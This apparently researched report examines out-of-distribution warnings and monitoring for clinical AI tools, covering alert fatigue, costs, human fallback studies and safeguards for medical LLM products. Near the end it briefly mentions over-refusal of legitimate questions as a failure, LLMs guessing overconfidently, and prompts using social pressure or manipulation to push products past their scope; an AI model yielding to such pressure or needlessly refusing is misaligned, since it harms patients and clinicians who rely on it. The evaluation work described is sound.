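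Recent data on a much rarer alert, which appeared only about 600 times in 2024, support this. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts between 2020 and 2024, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66%. They accepted 40% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a drug before, perhaps because nothing had gone wrong the last time, and 96% otherwise.

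Some evidence comes from people who watch monitors rather than write prescriptions. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies of alerts from wearable sensors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed, and in some hospitals staff switched the alarms off. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, also from 2026, describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10. If six radiologists share the 59 alerts, each sees about 10, or about 50 at the 30% setting. However, the nurses were judging their own vigilance, and nobody knows whether the same numbers apply to radiologists.

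Researchers also disagree about what they are measuring when they study alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one had a working definition of the term, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Most of the reviews counted alerts, overrides or acceptances. In one study they discuss, clinicians wrongly overrode drug interaction warnings more often than other kinds, though these were not the warnings they overrode most often overall. If the clinicians had only been tired of alerts, they would have ignored all kinds about equally. They may instead have underestimated the danger of drug interactions, in which case showing fewer warnings might not help.

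### How far this carries over to warnings about an AI tool

The finding about repetition probably applies best to OOD alerts. An intensive care patient with a pacemaker may have a chest X-ray every day, and an OOD detector could flag each one for the same harmless reason. In the two-trust NHS study, Luis and colleagues found implants and other medical devices in about a quarter of the flagged X-rays whose problems they describe.

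An 80% override rate for drug alerts is poor evidence that radiologists would ignore 80% of OOD warnings. A doctor overrides a drug alert by prescribing the drug anyway. A radiologist who sees an OOD warning, examines the film again and then agrees with the tool has done what the warning was for, but the record will look the same as if the radiologist had ignored it.

A drug alert typically stops a doctor in the middle of an order, whereas an OOD warning can appear beside the tool's answer on a film the radiologist is about to read anyway. That makes the OOD warning less annoying but easier to overlook. It can also be vaguer, because many OOD detectors can report only that a film is unusual, while a drug alert names two drugs and a danger. Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that didn't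 fit what they were doing at the time. Some said useless alerts no longer tired them because they had stopped relying on them, and a hospital could mistake that lack of fatigue for a sign that the alerts were working.

A legal duty could make this mistake more likely. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* found that administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to safety events, while the people who received it judged it by whether it changed care and improved outcomes. A compulsory OOD warning could satisfy administrators even if radiologists ignored it, and the hospital might not be free to remove it.

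The closest evidence comes from a monitor that warns about individual answers from a commercial AI tool. At Stanford, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) monitored an FDA-cleared product that looks for bleeding on brain CT scans (*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*). They trained five other models to do the same job and counted how many agreed with the product on each scan. The monitor advised less confidence when the product found a bleed and at most two of the five models agreed, or when it found no bleed and none agreed. The monitor looks for likely errors rather than unfamiliar scans, but it raises the same problem of too many alerts.

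On 2,919 scans, the product was wrong 592 times. All five models agreed with it on 138 of those errors, nearly a quarter. False alarms were few, but the value of the alerts depended on how common bleeding was. Where 30% of scans showed a bleed, as in Stanford's emergency department, 1.1% of the product's "no bleed" answers led to a false alarm, and correcting the flagged errors would improve accuracy by 3.4%. Where 5% of scans showed a bleed, as among outpatients, false alarms rose to 1.4% and the improvement shrank to 0.41%. For "bleed" answers, the improvement in accuracy exceeded the false-alarm rate in every setting.

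This comparison treats a needless second look as equal to a corrected error, which seems to undervalue the monitor when the error is a missed brain bleed. It also assumes that radiologists correct every flagged error, which overvalues the monitor. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, says in a policy brief that the monitor can reduce radiologists' mental burden. That is plausible, but the study measured only accuracy and false alarms.

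### What monitoring costs

No one seems to have published what it costs to build, validate and run an OOD monitor for a clinical tool. Luis and colleagues leave costs and staffing to future research. The available cost figures are for related work.

Ferrum Health, a company that sells AI governance software, cites a Stanford estimate that integrating one AI model into a hospital's workflow costs over $200,000. It puts the cost on its own platform at $44,250 per model, and its calculations include an annual licence of $345,000. Ferrum has a commercial interest in this comparison, and an OOD monitor would be only part of such a system. Still, a fixed licence fee costs more per tool at hospitals that use fewer tools. If one licence covers every tool, a hospital with 30 tools pays $11,500 a year for each, while a hospital with three pays $115,000.

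To build their brain-scan monitor, Fang and colleagues at Stanford trained five models on up to 18,370 labelled scans, and the benefit of more data levelled off at around 10,000. Each use would need a new labelled set. Software can now extract many of the labels from radiologists' reports, which should make labelling cheaper. A Mahalanobis-type OOD detector takes much less work to build, because it reuses a network and training data that the maker already has.

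Monitoring also takes staff. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organisations that make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each AI model. It adds that most health systems lack the staff or money to monitor AI comprehensively. Coleman and Pencina note that expertise in one tool doesn't transfer to the next, since checking a sepsis model takes different knowledge from checking a prostate cancer tool. They also warn that if every hospital validated the same product separately, the total national cost could greatly exceed the cost of developing it.

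That is a good argument for having the maker build and test the detector once, but the hospital still has to check the false alarm rate on its own films or pay someone to do so.

Nobody seems to have timed how long staff spend on a flagged case either. If each alert takes two minutes, 59 alerts take about two hours a day across the whole department, or 41 minutes for each misread OOD film flagged. At a 1% false alarm rate, the time per flagged error would be 14 minutes, and at 30% it would be more than three and a half hours. If radiologists would have noticed half of those errors without a warning, the time per additional error caught doubles. Spending 40 or even 80 minutes to catch a missed pneumonia seems acceptable, but spending seven hours does not, at least when the same radiologist could use that time to recheck ordinary films.

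At the 5% setting, a small hospital that reads 50 films a day would get about three alerts a day, and the monitor would flag a misread OOD film about once a week. The problem there is the expense of software, validation and technical support, not staff time. These cost nearly as much as in a large hospital, but the monitor would catch one-twentieth as many errors.

There appear to be no cost figures for emergency call centres, police forces or disaster agencies. The same arithmetic gives 59 alerts a day for a call centre that takes 1,000 calls, 10 of them OOD, but a call-taker can't spend two minutes on each alert.

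### Ways to reduce the alerts

Supporters of monitoring can reply that a requirement to check every input need not mean interrupting people for every flag. There are several alternatives to interruption, though hardly any evidence about them from trials.

One option is to set the threshold according to risk. Fang and colleagues at Stanford used different cut-offs for "bleed" and "no bleed" answers and suggest adjusting them to how common bleeding is. A hospital could accept more false alarms from a tool that looks for collapsed lungs than from one that measures bone age. A rule that also sorted whole products by risk, as Coleman and Pencina propose for surveillance, could exempt low-risk tools from monitoring.

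Silent logging avoids interruptions. It would work well for the scanner change, because the log would show a sudden run of flags with one cause. But a log is useless if nobody reads it, or if the platform deletes the data after 30 days, as in the NHS study.

The system can also withhold a doubtful answer instead of adding a warning to it. *A Clinical Decision Support System for Post-Surgical Cardiovascular Remote Monitoring* describes a design that suppresses predictions when it can't find sufficiently similar material to support them. Its developers plan to log the suppressed predictions for later review. In the worked example, withholding doubtful answers would stop about 5 wrong answers a day, but also about 54 correct ones. This is tolerable when a radiologist reads every film anyway, because the radiologist loses the tool's help on only 6% of films. It would be much worse in a clinic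 that uses the tool because it has no radiologist. Staff must also be able to tell a withheld answer from a normal result.

In batch review, one person goes through the day's flagged films in one session, so they can easily spot repeats and start with the highest scores. Some hospitals already monitor AI on a schedule. Luis and colleagues describe the Mayo Clinic's daily, weekly and annual checks on use, failures and drift. Batch review is fast enough for a slow-growing nodule, but a warning about a collapsed lung would come too late.

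A hospital can also limit the number of alerts it shows each day. If it shows only the first 20 at the 5% setting, about three will be correct, and every OOD film after the twentieth alert will pass without a warning. The Boston-area sepsis study simulated a related limit by muting alerts on a patient for eight hours after each one. The model's AUROC for single predictions fell from 62% to 53%, close to guessing, apparently because early false alarms muted later correct alerts. Muting should do less harm to OOD alerts if it applies only to repeated films of the same patient that the detector flags for the same reason, such as a pacemaker. That would require a detector that identifies the reason for each alert instead of giving only a score.

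The evidence for measures against alert overload comes mostly from drug alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a large US academic hospital whose staff received 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant on review. The hospital replaced the system with a more selective one that produced 75% fewer alerts, and clinicians accepted these more readily. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, researchers have shown only in single hospitals that it is feasible to rank alerts by severity, ask doctors to justify overrides, or use machine learning to suppress alerts. There appears to be no trial of any of these designs for out-of-distribution warnings.

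### What to measure

In the silent trial that would test detectors, hospitals could also record how many alerts each threshold produces, how many repeat an earlier one for the same patient or scanner, and how many are for films that the tool misread. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* shows how to do part of this for a model that predicts when children in intensive care will get worse. The model's developers replayed past admissions and counted the alerts for many combinations of threshold, prediction interval and muting period. A hospital could use the same method to reject an unworkable setting before any doctor saw an alert.

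Fatigue can only be measured with the alerts switched on. Ray and colleagues propose looking for a significant, lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. For OOD warnings, experts would have to decide which responses are appropriate, such as looking at the film again or disregarding the tool. A study should run for at least a year, since responses to the trial-recruitment alerts took months to decline. It should compare immediate warnings, withheld answers and daily batches of warnings, and record staff minutes and all spending. At least one small hospital and one emergency agency should take part, because the objection about cost is strongest there and the figures are missing.

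Regulators would also need to agree beforehand on how many alerts are too many. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found across 25 reviews that researchers consistently recommend monitoring AI in use but have few standard thresholds for acting on the results. If appropriate responses to alerts held steady for a year and each additional error caught took about an hour of staff time, alert fatigue would be a much weaker objection for that type of tool. If appropriate responses declined under every design that warns the doctor immediately, regulators could still require logging or withholding answers, but not another on-screen warning.

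## Whether a warning improves the human decision

Clinicians can respond to alerts for years without making better decisions. An OOD warning prevents an error only if someone notices it, relies less on the tool's answer as a result, and then reaches a better one.

Let n be the share of warnings that people notice, and r the share of those on which they set the tool's answer aside. Let h be their accuracy when they decide such cases alone, and a the tool's accuracy on the same cases. If they would otherwise have followed the tool, the warnings change accuracy on flagged cases by

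n × r × (h − a)

Suppose radiologists notice 80% of the warnings and disregard the tool's answer in half of those cases. If they are 20 percentage points more accurate than the tool on the films where they disregard it, accuracy across all films with a warning rises by 8 points. If they are 20 points less accurate, it falls by 8 points, and a more conspicuous warning would lower it further.

Nobody seems to have measured all four quantities for an OOD warning. Each available experiment covers one or two of them, usually for a different kind of message.

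### Alerts for emergency dispatchers

The Copenhagen dispatcher trial is good evidence on whether an alert changes what people do, although the software is now old. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) ran a program on emergency calls from September 2018 to December 2019. Every second, it estimated the likelihood of a cardiac arrest from the words spoken so far. When the estimate passed a threshold, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert on the main screen. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but those who heeded it were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor at once.

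The analysis covered 654 confirmed arrests that the program had detected. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.15). They took 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest, with or without the alert, although the alert appeared after about 1.4 minutes. If they had followed every alert, they would have recognised 22 more arrests.

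Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial to detect a ten-point improvement, but dispatchers without the alert missed only 9.5% of these arrests, so an improvement that large was impossible. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7.

Dispatchers also had some reason to distrust the alerts. The program caught 85% of all cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers, but only 18% of its alerts were right, close to the 16% in the example of the hospital that reads 1,000 films a day. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* adds that the program didn't explain its predictions, so dispatchers had little basis for telling correct alerts from false ones. Blomberg and colleagues think they should have trained the dispatchers more, and want the program to raise fewer false alarms.

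An OOD warning gives a dispatcher a reason to doubt the software but, unlike a cardiac arrest alert, it doesn't identify a condition or come with a set response, so the dispatcher still has to work out what is wrong with the patient. It also helps only people who rely on the software. If dispatchers mostly follow their own judgement, as they seem to have done in Copenhagen, a warning that the software can't process a caller's dialect will change few decisions, unless they take the absence of an alert to mean that there is no arrest.

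### Telling people that a model has deferred

An older experiment suggests that people can make good use of a warning if they don't see the model's doubtful answer. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 online participants whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A model had deferred to human judgement on all 80 photographs because its scores fell in a range where its predictions were often wrong. The researchers chose the photographs so that exactly half of the model's predictions were right. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both.

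Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with the warning alone. The averages in the paper imply about 56% with the prediction alone and 59% with both. Participants who saw the warning beside the prediction were therefore about as accurate as those who saw no message.

This is a case of automation bias. On photographs that the model got wrong, seeing its prediction without the note cut accuracy to 41.9%, compared with about 51% in the other conditions. Correct predictions helped less than wrong ones hurt, because people and the model tended to make mistakes on the same photographs, and people already agreed with most of the model's correct answers. People also followed the model more often when they were unsure (about 12% of judgements) than when they were confident (5%). A doctor is likely to be unsure about an unusual film too, so automation bias could be strongest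 on the cases that an OOD monitor flags.

Bondi and colleagues think the note made participants concentrate harder. But each participant saw all four kinds of photograph mixed together, so some may have taken less care over those without the note, which were just as hard. Part of the 3.5-point gain could therefore reflect worse performance on the photographs without the note. The researchers don't expect their exact results to hold for other tasks or for experts.

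A more recent experiment with clinicians was less encouraging. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 US clinicians written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have some, all or none of three conditions that are treated differently: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with an AI tool that scored the likelihood of each condition. For about half of the clinicians, chosen at random, the tool replaced its wrong scores with a message that it deferred to the clinician.

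The table gives results for the conditions the tool got wrong, plus a few correct scores that the researchers withheld to make the system less perfect.

| | No AI | Wrong score shown | Score withheld, with a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

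Withholding the wrong scores eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment but did not reduce the extra missed treatment. When the tool deferred, clinicians missed 11 more of every 100 conditions that needed treatment than when they worked without it. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in these patients.

Some clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the conditions that the tool did score may have come to mind more easily. Only the first explanation would also apply to an OOD monitor that withholds all of the tool's output for a film.

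Among the 78 clinicians who had used a decision support tool before, accuracy recovered fully when the tool deferred, and the rate of missed treatments was 2 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points higher for the rest. This suggests that training could help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference.

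The results also call for caution because these were survey cases, and the ones without AI always came first. The main statistical tests compare each group with its own unaided decisions, so they don't establish that the difference between 55% and 50% is real.

The study differs from OOD monitoring mainly because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. About 89% of the withheld scores were wrong. In the example of the hospital with 1,000 films, only about 9% of the answers that an OOD monitor withheld would be wrong, and clinicians might still misinterpret a missing answer.

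### Whether the person is a better fallback

A clinician who notices and acts on every warning still does harm if the tool would have been right more often than the clinician. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) compared people's judgments with those of simple models on OOD cases. Two models predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release or reoffend. The researchers trained them on defendants aged at least 25 or 26 and tested them on younger ones. A third model, trained on longer online biographies and tested on shorter ones, guessed people's professions. For each task, 1,296 online workers judged 10 familiar and 10 OOD cases, with various kinds of help or none.

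| Accuracy without help from each other | People, familiar | Model, familiar | People, OOD | Model, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The models lost much of their lead over people on OOD cases, but people also found the younger defendants harder. There was no task on which people with the model's help did significantly better on OOD cases than the model alone. Explanations that people could explore, for example by changing a defendant's age to see whether the prediction changed, didn't fix this.

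When the model was wrong about a defendant, people agreed with it less often on out-of-distribution cases than on familiar ones, even without a warning, but this did not happen with the biographies. The workers were not judges and the models were far simpler than today's, so the exact gaps are weak evidence about what would happen in a hospital. But the experiment does show that people do not always do better on cases that are unfamiliar to the model.

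Current systems can have a much larger lead. In October 2026 Microsoft AI announced results for MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and settle on a diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%. If physicians still scored 36% on out-of-distribution cases like those from the journal, MAI-DxO's accuracy could fall by more than 40 points and it would still be the better choice.

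The study doesn't show whether the lead would persist on OOD inputs. A case can be very hard for a generalist and still be familiar to a language model, particularly if the disease is well described in print. The simulated patient may also make the cases more familiar. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) explains that a second language model holds the case record and answers the questions. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that this second model may make up an answer if the record lacks one. An invented finding probably looks more typical than a real one from an unusual patient.

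The emergency cases also included only patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and excluded anyone sent straight to intensive care. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the records corrected 13 of the reference diagnoses, according to Libnanews.

The physicians' score probably understates how well a hospital could do with a flagged case. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, citing TechCrunch, points out that the physicians worked alone, whereas specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which consenting patients will use the system alongside their normal care. That study could help settle the question if the researchers also record which patients are unlike the cases in earlier tests.

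For now, the best fallback probably depends on why the case is unfamiliar. If a chest X-ray tool trained on adults is given a child's film, a radiologist who reads children's films every day is a good fallback. If neither the tool nor any local doctor has seen the disease, a specialist elsewhere or a second model built in a different way could be a better choice than that radiologist.

This also affects whether to hide the model's answer. Hiding it helped in the Serengeti experiment, where the model's predictions were no better than a coin toss. But if a tool is still much more accurate than the available doctor on OOD cases, hiding its answer would harm patients, and showing it with a warning would be safer. A rule that sent every flagged case to a person and hid the answer would help only if people do better than the tool on those cases, and hospitals would need to check this for each type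 of tool.

### The rushed clinician

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises an argument by W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, that the oversight of medical AI already expects too much of individual clinicians. National regulators such as the FDA leave clinicians to review the basis for an AI tool's recommendations and apply their own judgement. Hospitals are supposed to test tools locally, but many lack the staff and rely on their clinicians too. Both kinds of oversight therefore depend on the same clinician, who often knows little about how AI fails and has no time to find out. Medical schools can teach more about AI, but Price expects automation bias to persist, and teaching wouldn't give clinicians more time.

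If Price is correct, an OOD warning could add to the problem, because it gives a busy clinician one more thing to evaluate when the tool can help least. This would be hardest for poorly funded hospitals, where clinicians are most rushed. Clinicians often override drug alerts, which suggests they may also dismiss OOD warnings if evaluating them rarely seems worthwhile.

Supporters of monitoring can reply that it suits Price's short-term remedy, which is for regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited roles, with training and continued support. A radiologist in the example hospital should in theory be suspicious of all 1,000 answers a day if there is no monitor, whereas a monitor would give the department the clearer and more limited job of rechecking 59. The strength of this reply depends on the detector, though, which would still fail to flag most of the films that the tool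 misreads.

In the long term, Price wants regulators to evaluate AI systems as independent tools that can work in places with little medical expertise. Experts would audit random samples of the systems' output, so a clinician would not have to check every case. This would extend care to those places, and it fits the evidence that people often fail to improve on a model's answers.

But random audits would seldom find OOD cases. If 1% of films are OOD, an auditor who checks 100 films a week will see about one, perhaps weeks after the patient needed treatment. An OOD monitor could send such films to the auditor first, or to a specialist elsewhere in time to act. Price's argument is therefore stronger against sending warnings to bedside clinicians than against monitoring. His long-term plan may make monitoring more important, because no clinician would be there to notice that a patient is a child.

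### A randomised trial of the warning

None of these experiments tested an OOD warning in daily care. A trial for chest X-rays could follow the silent trial at the same hospitals, with the same detector and threshold. It would randomly assign each radiologist's working weeks to one of five arrangements:

- no AI tool
- the tool without OOD warnings
- the tool with a warning beside each flagged answer
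- the tool with flagged answers withheld
- the tool with the same number of warnings, placed on films at random

The detector would score every film in all five, even when nobody saw the score. Assigning whole weeks instead of single films would show whether radiologists become less careful with unflagged films once they get used to warnings. The weeks without the tool would show how well radiologists do alone on the films that the detector flags, which is h in the formula. If random warnings helped as much as real ones, the benefit would come from making radiologists look twice, and a hospital could get that without buying a detector.

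Experts would establish the right answers as in the silent trial, but without knowing the arrangement. They would count missed findings and false findings separately, because clinicians in Jabbour's experiment made fewer errors of one kind but not the other.

Suppose the final reading is wrong on 30% of flagged OOD films without warnings and on 25% with them. The trial would need about 1,250 such films in each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Ten hospitals of the size in the example could collect them in a little over two months, but readings by the same radiologist tend to be alike, so the trial would need somewhat more films and time. The case for requiring warnings on that type of tool would be strong if there were clearly fewer serious errors with real warnings than with random ones and errors on unflagged films did not rise.

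A live trial in an emergency call centre could take years to collect enough calls in rare dialects. Researchers could instead play recorded calls to dispatchers in a simulation, with a warning on half of them, and measure how many cardiac arrests the dispatchers recognise and how quickly.

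## Whether the check makes sense for large language models

A chest X-ray tool reads one kind of image and can give only a few answers. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, accepts any text and can reply in any words. That makes it much harder to say what counts as an unfamiliar input for an LLM.

### What counts as unfamiliar

An OOD detector needs something to compare the input with. The FDA explained in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for its advisory committee, that LLM training sets are often so large that even the developers can't know everything in them. The company that sells a medical product also usually didn't train the model, so it may never see the training text or the internal features that a distance-based detector measures.

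The seller could instead compare each question with those it used to test its own product, much as Coleman proposes for scans. But nearly every conversation is new in some way. The FDA gives the example of a chatbot that suggests diagnoses from a patient's laboratory values, vital signs and history, which may form a combination that never came up during development. Handling such combinations is much of the reason to use an LLM. A threshold low enough to catch strange cases would probably also flag many patients who describe a common complaint in an unusual way.

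LLMs also make serious errors on ordinary inputs. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026) cites a test in which six models made 1.2 million requests to patient-record software and often failed to detect when the patient's identity didn't match. A record can look normal even if it belongs to the wrong patient. In another test the paper cites, prompts that applied social pressure raised the share of harmful decisions by 20 models from 9.6% to 16%, even though such pressure doesn't make the medical question less familiar.

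### Outside the approved use, or beyond the model's knowledge

Suppose a company sells an LLM assistant that advises adults with type 2 diabetes about their medicines. A question can fall outside the product's approved use, outside what the model can answer reliably, or both.

| | Model can answer reliably | Model cannot answer reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Within the approved use | How to store insulin | Whether a diabetes drug launched last week is safe with the patient's other medicines |
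| Outside the approved use | How to treat a child's mild fever | How to treat a child with a disease that doctors first described last week |

For the X-ray tool, approved use and training data tend to overlap, because a company that trains a tool on adults will usually sell it for adults. An LLM can be very good at tasks the product isn't approved for. The approved use depends on the seller's instructions, while the model's abilities depend on its developer, who may change the model without involving the seller.

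A conversation can also cross the line gradually, beginning with information and ending with instructions to the patient. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists this among the FDA's concerns.

### Filtering by scope

A scope filter makes the product decline questions outside its approved use. The seller first lists the permitted topics and patients. A classifier or a second LLM then checks each message, along with the conversation so far, against the list. The draft answer can also be checked, since a permitted question can still lead to advice the product shouldn't give.

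The seller can test such a filter without seeing any training data, by writing thousands of on-topic and off-topic questions. The diabetes assistant's filter should stop the question about the child's fever. It would let through the question about the new drug, which is on topic, even if the model's training ended before the drug existed.

A stricter design lets the LLM conduct the conversation while fixed rules determine the medical advice. The LLM can still misunderstand the patient, but it can't invent a treatment. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) attributes roughly this design to UpDoc, a product the FDA cleared in December 2025. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive in 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device, so the department apparently doesn't count UpDoc as one.

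### Asking the same question several times

An LLM with little basis for an answer will often give different answers when someone repeats the question. Semantic entropy measures this disagreement. The product generates, say, ten answers, and a second model sorts them into groups that mean the same thing. If p_g is the share of answers in group g, then

semantic entropy = −Σ_g p_g log p_g

Suppose a doctor asks for the daily dose of a rarely used drug, and the model generates ten answers. If six amount to 5 mg, three to 10 mg and one to 50 mg, the entropy is 0.90. If all ten amount to 5 mg, the entropy is zero, even if each is worded differently. The method groups answers by meaning because grouping by exact wording would give 2.30 in both cases if every answer were worded differently. The seller then picks a threshold, as with any detector score.

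This method works on a model that the seller rents from another company, because it needs only the text of the answers. But generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computing as generating one. The method also misses any error that the model repeats every time. If an outdated dose is common in the training text, all ten answers may give it, and the entropy will be zero. A question with several good answers, such as which of three equivalent drugs to try first, can produce high entropy even when every answer is correct.

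### Stated confidence and abstention

The product can also prompt the model to state its confidence. This is useful if the stated confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. But a model can be calibrated on average and still badly overconfident on rare questions. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence, and is right on 92% of 950 common questions and 52% of 50 rare ones. Overall, 900 of the 1,000 answers are right, which matches the stated confidence, but almost half of the answers to rare questions are wrong. To detect this, a tester would have to score rare topics separately, which requires knowing in advance which topics are rare.

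Developers can train a model to abstain instead. Suppose training awards one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know", and minus c points for a wrong answer. If the probability of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p)c on average, so it beats abstaining only when

p > c / (1 + c)

With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. With a penalty of three points, answering pays only above 75%.

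Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess instead of abstaining on factual questions they can't answer correctly. In autumn 2026 the rates for leading models ranged from 4% to 59%, so a seller can't assume that a strong model will abstain rather than give a wrong answer.

These rates cover only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so they don't show how many of its answers are wrong. Suppose one model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, while another answers 500 correctly and guesses on 4% of the rest. The first gives 118 wrong answers and abstains 82 times, while the second gives 20 wrong answers and abstains 480 times. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and whether the user can get help elsewhere. The test also covers factual questions rather than patient care, so a model's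 rate in a clinic could be quite different.

For a rule, the spread between models matters more than any single figure. Two diabetes assistants with the same instructions and scope filter could behave very differently just because their sellers rented different models. A regulator would have to test the finished product and retest it whenever the underlying model changes. It would also need to measure how often the product declines questions needlessly, because a product could avoid guessing by declining every question.

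### Handing the case to a clinician

Abstention helps a patient only if someone else takes over. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, who work at Duke University, tested how much depends on this. They built a program that applies five groups of fixed rules to an LLM's draft answers. It checks whether the answer:

- has the required format
- stays within the model's authority
- is complete
- rests on correct use of other software
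- stays consistent when the question changes in ways that shouldn't matter

If the draft fails, the program prompts the model to repair it. If the answer still fails, the user gets it anyway unless hand-off is switched on. In that case, the user gets a deferral instead, and the case can go to a clinician.

Wu and colleagues tried the program on five models, using 200 synthetic scenarios and 200 based on hospital records. Without the program, 11–16% of answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old, broke a safety rule. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemma 4, a small open model, had the lowest rates, while two other small open models, Qwen 7B and Llama 8B, had the highest. With the program and hand-off, at most 6% of the outputs that users saw from any model broke a rule. With the program but without hand-off, the rate ranged from 0% to 50%. Qwen 7B did worst, largely because its answers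 were often too malformed for the program to get them repaired.

Violation rates with hand-off are low partly because a deferral message can hardly break the rules. They are a poor measure of how much help users got. More than 99% of Sonnet 4.5's answers reached the user, but fewer than half of the weaker models' answers did. On a separate set of 1,000 hard medical conversations, a small Llama model had a violation rate of 0% because the program let through only about one answer in ten. A hospital that used such a model would need clinicians to handle nearly everything, and the alert problem would return, worse than before.

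More seriously, an answer can follow every rule and still be medically wrong. In a larger test, the researchers ran Llama 70B on 2,935 scenarios drawn from patients at three hospitals. The violation rate was 0% with hand-off and 2.4% without. An emergency physician then reviewed 50 of the outputs without knowing which ones the program had passed. Of the 30 it had passed, the physician judged 5 potentially harmful, including 2 potentially catastrophic ones. The errors included a misread laboratory result, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug. With one reviewer and 30 answers, the true share of harmful answers could be anywhere from about 7% to 34%.

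An OOD monitor might well have missed these errors too, because nothing suggests that the cases were unusual. The 20 outputs that the program intercepted were all harmless, but the physician marked every one as missing critical information because they only told the user to consult a provider. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians who received a similar message missed more treatments than clinicians with no AI, so a hand-off should probably include the patient's details and the reason for deferring.

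### The FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the agency states on its page for the paper that it proposes no policy and sets no expectations for the evidence makers must submit. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it discusses.

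According to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the FDA assumes that nobody can test every input and compares the problem to training doctors, who qualify without facing every case they will later meet. It therefore suggests assessing a product's competency, first with benchmarks and then with evidence from real or realistic clinical use. That evidence could come from past cases, a silent trial, actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases, or a prospective study. The product might be judged against a panel of clinicians or a "median clinician in practice". Makers would test the finished product, not just the model inside it.

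Innolitics, a consultancy that helps makers through FDA review, lists ten proposed elements of the benchmarks. Several concern the limits of a product's competence:

- **Scope:** testers would try to push the product beyond its intended use through hostile prompts, emotional manipulation and long conversations. Refusing legitimate questions would also count as a failure.
- **Uncertainty:** the product should defer to a clinician when appropriate, and false confidence about contested or outdated information would be a safety failure.
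- **Escalation:** the product should recognise emergencies without sending everyone to hospital.
- **Subgroups:** tests would cover different dialects, accents and levels of literacy, as well as demographic groups.

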